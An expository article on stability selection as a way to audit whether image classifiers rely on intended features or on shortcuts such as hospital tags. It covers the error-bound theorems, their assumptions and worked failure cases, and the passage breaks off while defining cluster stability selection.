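# Stability selection as a test of whether a classifier relies on its intended features

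## The question, and what can be resampled

Stability selection is a statistical procedure for finding which variables in a dataset matter. It reruns an ordinary feature-selection method on many random subsets of the data and keeps the features that the method picks most of the time. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2009) introduced it for problems such as finding the few genes that govern a bacterium's vitamin production. Developers of machine-learning classifiers similarly need evidence that a trained classifier's decisions depend on the features they intended. Stability selection is one possible source of that evidence, tried first on data where the experimenter has planted the right answer.

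Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a neural network for detecting knee arthritis in radiographs, shortly before a hospital starts using it. She does not know that the network's answers depend on a hospital tag in the image. If the tag is correlated with arthritis in her test images as it was in the training images, she cannot detect the fault from the network's high accuracy.

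Real X-ray collections make such a fault possible. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* reports that networks could distinguish portable X-rays taken in one hospital's wards from those taken in its emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different makers, and the emergency department's images were archived with inverted colours and distinctive text. The researchers noticed these markings only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia rates also differed between the two groups of patients. A network that can identify the department could therefore use it to predict pneumonia without relying on the lungs, but it takes further evidence to show that a pneumonia classifier does this.

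### Informative, relied on, approved

An intended feature is a property of the input that the developers want the classifier's decision to depend on, such as a narrowed gap between the bones of the knee. A shortcut is a property, such as the tag, that predicts the label in the training data but that the developers do not want the decision to depend on. Reliance on a feature is how much a trained model's output changes when that feature changes and the rest of the input stays fixed. Adebayo and colleagues measure reliance on the tag directly. They paste the tag into images that lack it and that the model does not already assign to the class the tag marked in training, then count how often the model's answer changes to that class.

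Whether a feature is intended depends on what the developers want the classifier to do, not on anything in the data. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, use the example of sorting photographs into land birds and water birds. If the developers want the classifier to identify the bird, a water background is a shortcut. If they wanted it to identify the habitat, the background would be the intended feature and the bird's appearance would be the shortcut.

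Other researchers define shortcuts by prediction alone. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the target beyond what the core feature provides during training, but adds none during deployment. Water birds live near water, so the background may keep helping a classifier wherever it is used, and this definition would then not count the background as spurious. A developer who has to answer for the reasons behind a decision would still object to it. If shortcuts are instead defined by what developers approve of, a statistical test alone cannot identify them, because someone who knows the subject has to say which features are acceptable.

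Whether a feature is informative about the label, whether the model relies on it, and whether the model is sound are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) introduces availability, roughly how easily a model can extract and use a feature, because predictive power alone does not explain which features models rely on. A model may therefore rely on a more available feature and leave an informative one largely unused.

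A model can also rely on a feature that carries no information about the label. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, describe suppressors, which are features of this kind that help a model clean up the informative ones. Suppose a translucent watermark appears equally often on pictures of cats and of dogs. It gives no clue to the animal, but where it overlaps the animal, the best possible model has to take account of it in order to subtract it. Permutation importance measures how much worse a model does after someone shuffles one feature's values across the rows. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) likewise notes that a score above zero need not mean that the feature is associated with the label.

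To get a watermark that was informative, relied on and unwanted, Clark and colleagues put one on 80% of their dog pictures and 20% of their cat pictures. Networks trained on these scored 0.92 on new pictures marked in the same way. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, so guessing gives 0.5. The score fell to 0.79 on test pictures where half of each class had the watermark. Networks trained on evenly marked pictures scored 0.89 on the same test. The drop is a change in the networks' behaviour, so it is evidence that they relied on the watermark.

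Many audits do not provide that evidence. The toolkit in *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) looks for traces of sex, age or race in a network's internal representation of an X-ray, beyond what the diagnosis explains. Finding such traces shows that the network encodes the attribute, but not that its output depends on it. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* treats encoding and dependence as separate quantities and tests whether they rise and fall together. Even a map of the image regions a model is sensitive to can mislead. In *Mask of Truth*, the researchers covered parts of medical images and warned, based on their work with retinal photographs, that a network may focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature inside it.

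### Resamples, base selectors and selection frequencies

A resample is a random selection of the rows of a dataset, where each row is one patient or one image. Meinshausen and Bühlmann draw half of the rows each time. The bootstrap draws rows with replacement, so some appear more than once and others are left out. The base selector is the method that chooses a set of features from each resample. The standard example is the Lasso, a form of linear regression with a penalty that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero and so selects the features whose coefficients remain non-zero. A feature's selection frequency is the share of resamples in which the base selector chooses it. If the Lasso picks a gene in 83 of 100 resamples, the gene's selection frequency is 0.83. Features above a threshold count as stable, and the software described in *RobustModelMaker* (2026) sets that threshold at 70%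 by default. A feature below the threshold may still be informative, for instance if it duplicates one that the selector has already chosen.

The base selector determines what a selection frequency measures. Running the Lasso on a table of inputs and labels gives frequencies that describe the data, not the engineer's trained network. To learn which features a classifier relies on, she needs a base selector that uses a trained model, such as one that computes an importance score for each feature from the model and keeps the features above a cut-off. Any faults in the score then affect the frequency too.

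Experimenters usually find such faults with planted signals, which are features whose true role they know because they put them into the data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann already did a version of this when they scrambled the readings of all but six genes, so that choosing any of the scrambled genes was a mistake.

### Four things to vary

"Resampling" covers several experiments that answer different questions about a classifier.

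| What varies | What stays fixed | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Training rows, with retraining | The training procedure | What does this training procedure tend to use? |
| Seed | The training rows and the procedure | How much of the result comes from chance in training? |
| Rows used to examine one model | The trained model | Is the measurement of this model precise? |
| Environment | The task | Does the feature keep its value elsewhere? |

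Retraining on new rows is the nearest equivalent of the original method. *RoSHAP* (2026) describes a loop that resamples the training data, refits the model, and recomputes the attribution scores, which are the numbers an explanation method gives to the parts of an input for their share in the output. The result describes a family of models. If the hospital tag passes the cut-off in 60 of 100 retrained networks, the training procedure is prone to the shortcut, but the engineer can find out whether her own network behaves like the 60 or the other 40 only by examining it.

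The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each, and measured test performance. Resampling the data caused the most variance, generally more than twice as much as changing the initial weights. These results only hint at how much the features vary, since two networks with equal scores can rely on different features. In *Adversarial LassoNet*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the features directly by training LassoNet, a network with a built-in way of switching inputs off, on images of digits whose colour was correlated with the label. Across random initialisations, the sets of inputs that the network kept had an overlap of 0.456, so fewer than half of the inputs kept by either of two runs were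 kept by both. An experimenter who changes the rows and the seed together can't tell which one changed the result. Clark and colleagues avoided this problem by using every combination of five random splits of the data and five initialisations.

An auditor who has only the finished model can still measure its reliance on a feature and resample the rows used to do so. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines "model reliance" for one fixed model by comparing its error after a feature's values are swapped between rows with its error on the original rows. The result varies with the rows in the sample. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) leaves a language model unchanged, resamples the examples used to find the internal units tied to a language, and recomputes the chosen set each time. It replaces units whose effect keeps the same sign in fewer than, for example, 90% of resamples. High agreement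 across resamples means that the measurement is repeatable, but it may still be wrong. Clark and colleagues found that five popular attribution methods highlighted the watermark even in networks trained without one.

An environment is a source of data, such as a hospital or a period, in which the link between a shortcut and the label may differ. Random halves of one hospital's radiographs share that hospital's tags and scanners, so changing the environment is the only one of these experiments designed to break the link. For this reason, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* calls for testing on images from a varied collection of other hospitals. Changing the environment works for hospital tags, but much less well for the water behind water birds, because the water is also there in the next environment.

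### Why sparsity matters

Meinshausen and Bühlmann built stability selection for data with many named variables, and they assume sparsity, meaning that most of the variables have no effect. Their gene dataset has 4,088 columns and 115 samples. Each column represents the same gene in every resample, so one can count how often the selector picks that gene.

Pixels lack both properties. The pixel in a given position may show bone in one radiograph and background in the next. Neighbouring pixels are also nearly identical, and *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) points out that stability selection gives a low score to a true signal that is highly correlated with other features. If a tag covers 50 nearly identical pixels and the selector picks one of them at random in each resample, each pixel is selected only about 2% of the time, far below any threshold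 in use, even though some part of the tag is selected every time. Meinshausen and Bühlmann allow for counting how often at least one member of a group is chosen, which would raise the tag's frequency to 100%. But someone has to define that group first, and the engineer does not know that the tag exists.

Internal units are harder still. Sankaran (2021), in *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features*, notes that a unit in one training run need not have any relationship with the unit of the same number in the next, so we can't count how often a unit recurs until we have matched units across runs. Networks also tend to spread one pattern over many units. Researchers try to undo this with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to express a model's internal activations as a combination of a few active units. But *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites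 a finding by Paulo and Belrose that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different features.

### Has anyone run the whole test?

A full trial on a classifier would plant both an intended feature and a shortcut, retrain on many resamples, apply a base selector to every trained model, and record how often it selects each planted feature. It would then compare those frequencies with the classifier's reliance on each feature, measured separately by changing the features and observing the output. Eight searches (six of arXiv, one of PubMed and one of the wider web) found no published study that does all of this.

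Sankaran comes closest. The study simulates 10,000 small images of tumour slides from known properties, such as the number and size of cells, and computes each patient's prognosis from those properties without noise. It trains convolutional networks and two other kinds of feature learner on 20 bootstrap resamples each. It then rotates the learned features from all the runs into a common set of coordinates and applies stability selection, with the Lasso as base selector, to rows not used in training. The convolutional networks' features varied most from run to run, but the Lasso selected them more often than the other learners' features. Each cluster of units mixed several of the known properties. The outcome is a number rather than a class, and the simulated data contain no shortcut. The selected coordinates are abstract directions, which a developer would find hard to approve or reject.

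The other closely related studies each lack a different part of the test. Huang and colleagues studied a classifier with a planted colour shortcut and raised the overlap between runs to 0.519 by training on slightly perturbed inputs. But overlap between whole sets does not show whether colour or shape recurred, and the runs differ in seed, not in rows. In *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (2023), the researchers retrained networks on ten resamples but averaged the importance scores, and an average cannot distinguish a feature that matters a little in every run from one that matters a great deal in two. *Benchmarking EEG feature families for ADHD research in children and adolescents* (2026) reports selection counts beside attribution scores for classifiers trained on brain recordings. One measure of coherence between two electrodes was chosen in 15 of 15 fits and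 one wavelet measure in a single fit, but these features come from real recordings, and nobody knows their true role. The main text on Cajas and colleagues' shortcut-detection toolkit describes more than 20 methods but does not name stability selection.

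## How stability selection works and what its theorems guarantee

Until someone runs a full trial on a classifier, trust in a high selection frequency rests partly on theorems that limit how many irrelevant features pass the threshold by chance. The first theorem applies to methods like the Lasso and requires strong assumptions about the irrelevant features. A later version covers any procedure that selects a set of features from rows of data, including one that trains a neural network, but it guarantees less.

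### The linear model and the Lasso

In a linear model, the outcome in each row is a weighted sum of that row's features plus random noise:

Y = Xβ + ε

X is the data table, with n rows and one column for each of p features. Y holds the outcome for each row, β holds one coefficient per feature, and ε is the noise. Features with non-zero coefficients are signal variables, and the rest are noise variables. The task is to identify which are which using only X and Y.

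Ordinary least squares looks for the β with the smallest squared prediction error. It gives almost every feature some weight, and when there are more features than rows it has no unique answer. The Lasso adds a charge for every unit of coefficient and minimises

‖Y − Xβ‖² + λ(|β₁| + … + |βₚ|)

λ sets the size of the penalty. When λ is high enough, all the coefficients are zero, and as it falls, features enter the model. The same penalty can be used with logistic regression when the label is binary.

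λ is hard to choose. Analysts often use cross-validation, which picks the λ that predicts best on held-out rows, but this tends to select too many features. Melikechi and Miller (2024), in *Integrated path stability selection*, simulated datasets with 200 rows and 1,000 features, of which 20 were signal features. The cross-validated Lasso selected about 14 of the 20, along with more than 50 noise features.

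### The algorithm

Meinshausen and Bühlmann leave the Lasso as it is and run it many times:

1. Choose a range of values for λ, starting from one so high that no feature enters.
2. Draw half of the rows at random, without replacement.
3. Run the Lasso on this half-sample at every λ in the range and record which features it chooses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 100 times, with a new half-sample each time.
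5. For each feature and each λ, compute the selection frequency.
6. Keep the features whose highest frequency anywhere in the range reaches the threshold π, usually a number between 0.6 and 0.9.

Hofner, Boccuto and Göker (2014), in *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations*, use a simpler variant. On each half-sample, the selector adds features until it has q of them. The selection frequencies of all the features then add up to q, so at most q/π features can pass the threshold π, or 31 features when q = 28 and π = 0.9. Hofner and colleagues advise making q large enough to hold every signal variable, since otherwise the selector will stop before adding them all and some will miss the threshold.

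When the Lasso has more features than rows, fitting half the data takes a quarter of the computation needed to fit all of it, so 100 runs take about as much computation as 25 full fits. For a neural network, training computation is closer to proportional to the number of rows, so 100 runs would take about as much as 50 full trainings.

Each subsample must contain half the data because, as Hofner and colleagues explain, the proof of the error bound depends on that size. Larger resamples would need a different theorem. The selection frequencies therefore describe what the selector does with half the data. Shah and Samworth (2011) point out in *Variable selection with error control* that these frequencies are generally biased estimates of what it would do with all the data. This could matter for a network that learns an obvious hospital tag from a few hundred radiographs but needs thousands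 to learn the gap between the bones.

### The bound on false selections

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's main guarantee is an upper limit on the expected number of false selections:

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

V is the number of noise variables that pass the threshold, and E(V) is its average over datasets drawn in the same way. There are p features in total. On average, the base selector chooses q of them from one half-sample, counting every feature it chooses at any λ in the range. The threshold π must be above one half.

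Suppose there are 1,000 features and the threshold is 0.9, so that 2π − 1 is 0.8. If the selector chooses about 28 features per half-sample, q² is about 800 and the bound is 800 / (0.8 × 1,000) = 1, meaning that at most one noise variable passes on average. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 with the same q raises the bound to 4. A user who wants at most a 5% chance of any false selection can aim for an expected 0.05 false selections, which limits q to about 6 at a threshold of 0.9. The bound grows with the square of q, so it is useful only when the selector chooses few features. If it chose 500 of the 1,000, the bound at a threshold of 0.9 would be 312.

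A false selection here is the selection of a feature whose true coefficient is zero. If a hospital tag helps predict arthritis when the other features are already known, its true coefficient is non-zero, so V does not count it, even if the developers object to its use.

The theorem assumes that the rows are independent draws from the same distribution. Two radiographs of the same knee are not independent, so an auditor would have to sample whole patients rather than single images. The theorem also makes two assumptions about the selector.

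The first assumption is that the noise variables are exchangeable, so swapping them with one another doesn't change the probabilities of the selector's choices. According to Hofner and colleagues, this means in practice that every noise variable has the same chance of selection, so all of them should be equally correlated with the signal variables. Random designs satisfy the assumption if the noise variables are independent, or if they are jointly normal with the same correlation between every pair. Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that the assumption is stronger than is desirable. Image features are unlikely to meet it, since a patch of background beside the hospital tag and a patch in the opposite corner have different correlations with the other features.

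The selector must also do no worse than random guessing. With 10 signal variables among 1,000 features, it must choose on average at least one signal variable for every 99 noise variables, which almost any sensible method does. Together, the two assumptions ensure that the selector picks any given noise variable from a half-sample with probability at most q/p, which is 2.8% in the example.

### Complementary pairs

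Shah and Samworth object that Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound applies to an average over every possible half-sample. Users typically draw about 100 half-samples, but even a dataset of 15 rows has 6,435 subsets of seven. Shah and Samworth also consider exchangeability a very strong assumption. Their version, complementary pairs stability selection, shuffles the rows, splits them into two non-overlapping halves, and runs the selector on each. Repeating this 50 times gives 100 runs.

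The pairs allow a short proof. If a feature reaches a frequency of 0.9 over 50 pairs, it is missing from at most 10 of the 100 runs. Those misses affect at most 10 pairs, so the selector chose the feature from both halves in at least 40 pairs. In general, if a feature has frequency π, the selector chose it from both halves in at least a fraction 2π − 1 of the pairs.

A feature that the selector seldom picks will rarely be picked from both halves of a pair. Let h be the feature's selection probability, the chance that the selector picks it from a fresh sample of half the size. The two halves share no rows, so their results are independent and the chance of a double selection is h². The expected share of double selections across the 50 pairs is also h², even though the pairs reuse the same rows and are not independent of one another.

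The last step uses Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative and has an average of m, the chance that it reaches a level t is at most m/t. The chance that the feature passes the threshold is therefore at most h²/(2π − 1). For h = 0.028 and π = 0.9, this bound is about one in 1,000. Summing it over 1,000 features gives about one expected false selection, as in Meinshausen and Bühlmann's formula. Their two assumptions are needed only to guarantee that h is at most q/p for every noise variable.

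Shah and Samworth drop these assumptions and group features by how likely a single run on one half-sample is to select them, not by whether they are signal or noise. They call this probability low if it is at most some value θ, and they recommend setting θ to the average, q/p. They prove that the expected number of low-probability features that pass the threshold π is at most θ/(2π − 1) times the expected number of such features that a single run selects.

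In their example, the selector picks 50 of 1,000 features and the threshold is 0.6. Then θ is 0.05 and the fraction in the bound is 0.05/0.2, or a quarter. If 40 of the 50 features picked in a typical run are rarely selected ones, at most 10 of them pass the threshold on average. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers the fraction to one sixteenth. Shah and Samworth also prove a tighter bound that applies when the distribution of the share of double selections has a single peak, as it generally did in their simulations. With 50 pairs and a threshold of 0.6, the tighter bound lowers the fraction from a quarter to about 13%.

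The theorem assumes nothing about how well the selector performs or how it works. The bound would therefore apply if an auditor trained a network on each half, scored the features and kept those above a cut-off. She would need a fresh seed for every run to keep the two halves independent. If one class is rare, she could also give every half the same proportion of each class, as Shah and Samworth did with tissue samples from colon tumours. They note that the theory still holds for data with those proportions.

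The bound is general because it covers only features with low selection probability, which measures how often the selector picks a feature, not whether the feature is relevant. If the selector picks an irrelevant feature 40% of the time, that feature does not count as rarely selected, but its chance of passing a threshold of 0.9 is still at most 0.16/0.8, or 20%. If the selector picks it 90% of the time, the formula gives a number above 1, which sets no limit.

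Hofner and colleagues play down this gap, arguing that a variable is hard to think of as noise if it is so strongly correlated with the signal that the selector picks it more often than average. Their argument is reasonable in a search for genes, where such a variable may be a useful lead, but it is less reassuring in an audit of a classifier. For example, Clark and colleagues' watermark, which attribution methods highlighted even in networks trained without a watermark, could have a high h and still be a false finding.

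The bound also does not limit omissions at the usual thresholds. Shah and Samworth prove a matching limit on how many features with high selection probability fail to pass, but it holds only for thresholds below one half, while the limit on false selections holds only above one half. A feature that the selector picks in 80% of half-samples will usually miss a threshold of 0.9. The engineer therefore cannot conclude that the network does not use the hospital tag just because the tag is absent from the stable set.

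### When the Lasso is wrong in every half-sample

Some of the Lasso's errors are systematic and persist however many rows of data it has. Meinshausen and Bühlmann give an example with 200 features, of which only the first two affect the outcome, each with a coefficient of 1. These two are uncorrelated with each other, but a third feature, which has no effect of its own, has a correlation of ρ with each of them. When ρ is above 0.5, the Lasso always includes the third feature.

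This happens because the Lasso penalizes the total absolute size of the coefficients. If ρ is 0.6, one unit of coefficient on the third feature partly replaces 0.6 units on each of the first two, or 1.2 units in total. The Lasso penalizes one unit instead of 1.2, so it favors the third feature. If ρ is 0.4, one unit replaces only 0.8 units, and the Lasso leaves the third feature out.

The general rule is the irrepresentable condition. For every noise variable k, it requires

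|sign(β_S)ᵀ (X_SᵀX_S)⁻¹ X_SᵀX_k| < 1

Here X_S contains the columns of the signal variables, X_k is the column of the noise variable, and sign(β_S) lists the signs of the true effects. To check the condition, one regresses the noise variable on the signal variables, multiplies each coefficient by the sign of the corresponding true effect, and adds up the results. The total, which is 2ρ in the example, must stay between −1 and 1. The condition is sufficient, and almost necessary, for the Lasso to find exactly the right features as the sample size grows.

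Half-sampling does not fix the problem, because the correlation is about the same in each half. The third feature's selection probability is close to 1, and Shah and Samworth's bound does not cover features with probabilities that high.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's remedy is the randomised Lasso, which also varies the penalty. In each run, every feature k gets a random weight W_k between some number α and 1, and its penalty becomes λ|β_k|/W_k. They prove their theorem for a version in which each weight is either α or 1. If α is 0.5, a run of this version doubles the penalty on some features and leaves it unchanged on the others.

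Randomizing the penalties removes the third feature's advantage in some runs. Take ρ = 0.6, and suppose a fair coin decides whether each feature's penalty is doubled. The third feature is left out when its penalty is doubled and the penalty on at least one of the two signal variables is not. This happens in three of the eight equally likely combinations, so in a large sample the third feature's selection frequency falls from about 1 to about 0.63. The two signal variables remain near 1, because the third feature can replace only part of what they contribute. A threshold of 0.9 now keeps the signal variables and excludes the third feature, but a threshold of 0.6 would still keep all three.

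Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove more generally that, if the threshold is high enough, the randomised Lasso selects no noise variables and finds every signal variable whose coefficient is large enough, with a probability that approaches 1 as the problem grows. Setting λ above the required minimum may make it miss signal variables but does not let noise variables in. The theorem requires a condition on sparse eigenvalues instead of the irrepresentable condition. Sparse eigenvalues measure how far a combination of a limited number of columns can shrink or stretch. Roughly, no such combination may come close to cancelling out.

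The theorem's constants make this condition demanding. Even with seven signal variables, the minimum the theorem allows, the condition applies to sets of nearly 4,000 columns. Columns in a set that large can be linearly independent only if the data have at least as many rows. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's gene data had 115 rows, so the theorem does not cover their experimental result, in which the randomised Lasso separated the six unscrambled genes from the rest.

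Nearly identical columns also violate the condition. If a hospital tag appears on almost exactly the knees with a narrowed gap, subtracting one column from the other nearly cancels both, and the theorem does not guarantee that random penalties will separate them. A low α makes irrelevant features less likely to pass, but it can also bring the reweighted columns closer to cancelling. Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommend values between 0.2 and 0.8.

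### Integrated path stability selection

Stability selection often keeps very few features. Melikechi and Miller attribute this to loose bounds on the number of false selections. A user who wants at most one false selection sets q low enough to meet that limit even in the worst case the formula allows, which stops the Lasso before many signal variables have entered. In their simulation, the older versions of stability selection usually made no false selections but also found few of the 20 signal variables.

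Their alternative, integrated path stability selection, uses the same half-samples but combines the frequencies differently. Instead of taking a feature's highest frequency over the range of λ, it converts each frequency x into (2x − 1)³, counts frequencies below one half as zero, and averages the results over the range. A frequency of 0.6 contributes 0.008 and a frequency of 0.9 contributes 0.512. A feature therefore scores well if the selector picks it often across much of the range. For B pairs of half-samples, the bound is

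E(V) ≤ (1/τ) × the average over λ of [q²/(B²p) + 3(B − 1)q⁴/(B²p³) + (B − 1)(B − 2)q⁶/(B²p⁵)]

where τ is the cut-off for the averaged score, and q is now the expected number of features chosen at a single value of λ.

The improvement is easiest to see with only one value of λ, where a cut-off of 0.008 keeps exactly the same features as ordinary stability selection with a frequency threshold of 0.6. With 1,000 features, 50 selected per run and 50 pairs, Meinshausen and Bühlmann's formula gives an upper bound of 12.5 false selections, while the new formula gives 0.17.

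Both formulas describe the same rule here, so the difference comes entirely from a stronger assumption. For Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound, it is enough that the chance of selecting a noise variable from both halves of one pair is at most (q/p)². Melikechi and Miller also assume that the chance of selecting it from both halves of three different pairs is at most (q/p)⁶, the bound that three fresh datasets would give. But all the pairs come from the same rows, so a noise variable that happens to track the label in this dataset will tend to be chosen in pair after pair. The assumption can still hold if the selector picks noise variables sufficiently less often than the average feature.

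Melikechi and Miller concede that the condition is unlikely to hold in general and tends to fail when signal and noise variables are highly correlated. In their tests on simulated data where neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.9, only a small proportion of the noise variables violated it within the range of λ that the method uses. This supports the method for data of that kind, but the much smaller number of expected errors still depends on the condition holding.

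*Nonparametric IPSS* (Melikechi, Dunson and Miller, 2024) extends the method to any importance score. The selector keeps the features whose scores are at least λ, which is now a threshold instead of a penalty, and the theory applies unchanged. The paper uses scores from ensembles of decision trees and leaves scores from deep learning to future work. With a neural network, the condition on noise variables becomes an assumption about the attribution method. An attribution method that highlights irrelevant watermarks in most runs would violate it.

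### When both halves start from the same pretrained network

Developers of image classifiers often take a network pretrained on a large general collection of images and fine-tune it on their own data. If an auditor fine-tunes the same pretrained network on both halves, the two runs share a starting point. In Shah and Samworth's proof, the chance of a double selection is h × h only because the two results are independent. With a shared starting point, whether the results are still independent depends on the pretraining data.

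Suppose first that the pretraining data had no connection with the auditor's rows. Once the starting weights are fixed, each result depends only on its own half of the rows and its own seed. The two results are therefore independent given those weights, and the proof still holds. But h is now the selection probability for that particular starting network, so the guarantee covers only fine-tuning from that network. The same reasoning applies if every run uses the same seed.

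This restriction can matter a lot. Suppose that one in 20 pretrained networks already contains a detector for hospital tags, and that the selector always chooses the tag after fine-tuning from one of these networks and never chooses it after fine-tuning from any other. Averaged over all starting networks, the tag's selection probability is only 5%. If the results on the two halves were independent, the selector would choose the tag on both in 0.25% of pairs, but because the halves share a starting network, it does so in 5%. With a threshold of 0.9, the formula would put the tag's chance of passing at no more than about 0.3%, but the true chance is 5%. To make a claim about pretrained networks in general, the auditor would have to draw a new one independently for every run.

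The problem is more serious if the pretraining data included the auditor's own rows, as when a hospital pretrains a network on its whole archive. The starting weights carry information from both halves into both runs. Fixing the weights no longer makes the results independent, so the proof gives no limit on double selections. The simplest precaution is to keep the audit rows out of the pretraining data.

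In *Causal Stability Selection*, Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi (2026) face a similar difficulty in finding the patient characteristics that change how well a medical treatment works. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment, so they first train a model to estimate each patient's benefit and then select the features that explain the estimates. For each half-sample, the model trains on all the rows outside it, including the other half.

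Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi assume, rather than prove, that repeated selection of an irrelevant feature is as rare as their bound requires. Their assumption is weaker than Melikechi and Miller's because it has to hold only on average over λ. In their main simulations, false discoveries stayed at or below the target rate, which suggests that the method can still work when the halves share data. They also prove another bound, which needs the assumption only for selection with the true benefits known, and adds a term for errors caused by estimation and overlapping resamples. For that term to vanish, the size of the resamples must grow more slowly than the square root of the number of rows. With 10,000 radiographs, the square root is 100, so this bound gives no useful limit to an auditor who fine-tunes on halves of 5,000.

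## Why a shortcut can be stable across resamples

The theorems limit how many features pass the threshold by chance, but a shortcut can pass because it predicts the label in the population that the rows come from. It therefore also predicts the label in nearly every half of those rows, so a good selector will keep finding it.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound does not count a shortcut as a false selection, and Shah and Samworth's version does not protect against shortcuts either. In their view, stability selection can at best keep the features that the base selector is likely to pick and drop the others. If the base selector tends to pick a shortcut, stability selection will keep it.

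### A shortcut that comes first every time

Suppose the engineer has 1,000 radiographs, half of them from patients with arthritis. A feature agrees with the label when it is present on a radiograph of an arthritic knee or absent from one of a healthy knee. In the population the radiographs come from, the tag agrees with the label 95% of the time and the narrowed gap 85% of the time. Among patients with the same label, the tag and the gap are independent. The base selector takes 500 radiographs and picks the single feature that agrees with the label most often.

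The expected difference in agreement is 0.10. Its variance per radiograph is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.175, so its standard error over 500 radiographs is √(0.175/500), or about 0.019. The tag's expected lead is more than five standard errors. In a fresh sample of 500 radiographs, the chance that the selector picks the narrowed gap is less than one in a million, so the tag's selection frequency will be 1 or very close to it.

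Collecting more radiographs of the same kind makes the tag more stable, because the selector measures the tag's advantage more precisely. With only 50 radiographs in each half-sample, the standard error would be 0.059 and the selector would pick the tag about 95% of the time.

A selector that can keep several features gives a result that looks better but is no safer. The best possible classifier for these data uses both features. It adds 2.9 if the tag is present and subtracts 2.9 if it is absent, does the same with 1.7 for the narrowed gap, and answers "arthritis" if the total is positive. (The weights are the logarithms of 0.95/0.05 and 0.85/0.15.) With enough data and a light penalty, the Lasso version of logistic regression would select both features in nearly every half-sample, and the engineer would find the intended feature in her stable set. Yet when the two features disagree, the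 answer always follows the tag. When both are present, the probability of arthritis is 99%. Removing the narrowed gap lowers it to 77%, which leaves the answer unchanged, while removing the tag lowers it to 23%, which reverses the answer. The intended feature can therefore have a selection frequency of 1 even when every answer the classifier gives follows the shortcut.

Steinmann and colleagues note that a shortcut can predict better than the intended feature when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones. They also distinguish two origins of spurious correlations. World-induced correlations exist outside the dataset, like the one between water birds and water. Sampling-induced correlations come from the way people collected the data, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the pictures of water birds. Resampling does not remove sampling-induced correlations, because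 each half-sample comes from the same distorted collection, with the same signatures on the same birds.

### What resampling rows does remove

Resampling works well against associations that exist only by chance. With 100 radiographs and 1,000 features whose values are set by coin flips, the best feature will agree with the label on about 66 radiographs, and a selector run on all the data will pick it. In a random half-sample of 50 radiographs, other features also match the label by chance, and the best of them typically agrees with it about 73% of the time. The feature picked from the full data ranks first in only about one half-sample in ten, far below any usual selection threshold.

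Resampling can also remove a cue that appears in very few examples. Suppose three of the 1,000 radiographs have a pen mark, and all three show arthritis. About half of the half-samples will contain at least two of them. If the selector needs two examples to select the mark, the mark's selection frequency will be about 0.5, which is below a threshold of 0.6. If one example is enough, the frequency will be about 0.88 and the mark will pass. The hospital tag, by contrast, appears on about 500 radiographs, and nearly every half-sample contains between 225 and 275 of them.

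These effects are useful, especially for a selector that overfits, and are what we would expect from the theorems. They concern accidents of a particular dataset. The word "spurious" covers both these accidents and dependable but unwanted cues, so a claim that resampling removes spurious parts of a circuit (a small part of a network said to carry out a particular behaviour) may be true only of the accidents.

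### Five copies of the same shortcut

Stability selection can also fail in the opposite direction and miss a shortcut that every fitted model uses. Suppose the tag comes with a particular X-ray machine, and the engineer's table has five nearly identical columns that identify the machine: the tag, the image size, the exposure setting, the border style and the machine's serial number. The Lasso stops after two features, so in each half-sample it keeps the narrowed gap and one of these five columns, effectively at random.

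Each of the five columns then has a selection frequency of about 20%, and the gap has a frequency of 100%. With a threshold of 60%, the stable set contains only the gap. This is the result the engineer hoped for, although all 100 fitted models relied on the machine.

Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove that the Lasso can behave in this way. In their model, the outcome is

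Y = βZ + X₃ + ε

where β is slightly larger than 1, so the variable Z matters more than X₃. Nobody observes Z. The analyst sees X₃ and two proxies, X₁ and X₂, each of which equals Z plus a little noise. As the number of rows grows, the probability that the Lasso first takes one of the proxies and then takes X₃ approaches 1, and each proxy is equally likely to be the one it takes. The expected selection frequencies therefore approach one half for each proxy and 1 for X₃, even though either proxy alone would predict the outcome better than X₃.

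The proof covers a narrow case. β must lie in a range just above 1 that shrinks as the data grow, and each half-sample must have more than 40,000 rows. If Z is much more important than X₃, the Lasso may select the second proxy before X₃. In the engineer's case, selecting two machine columns per half-sample would give each of the five a frequency of about 40%, which is still too low to pass. The effect also appears in much smaller datasets. Faletto and Bien simulated 200 rows with ten proxies for a hidden variable, ten weaker signal features and 80 noise features. In the dataset they display, the proxies were selected less often than many of the weaker signal features.

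The split is even only on average over many datasets. In a single dataset, one copy may happen to match the labels slightly better than the others. All the half-samples come from that dataset, so this copy will get more than its share of selections and may even pass the threshold, though the engineer can't count on that.

The repair is to count groups, as Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggested. Cluster stability selection takes a division of the features into clusters and computes, for each cluster C,

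Θ(C) = the share of half-samples in which the selector picks at least one feature from C

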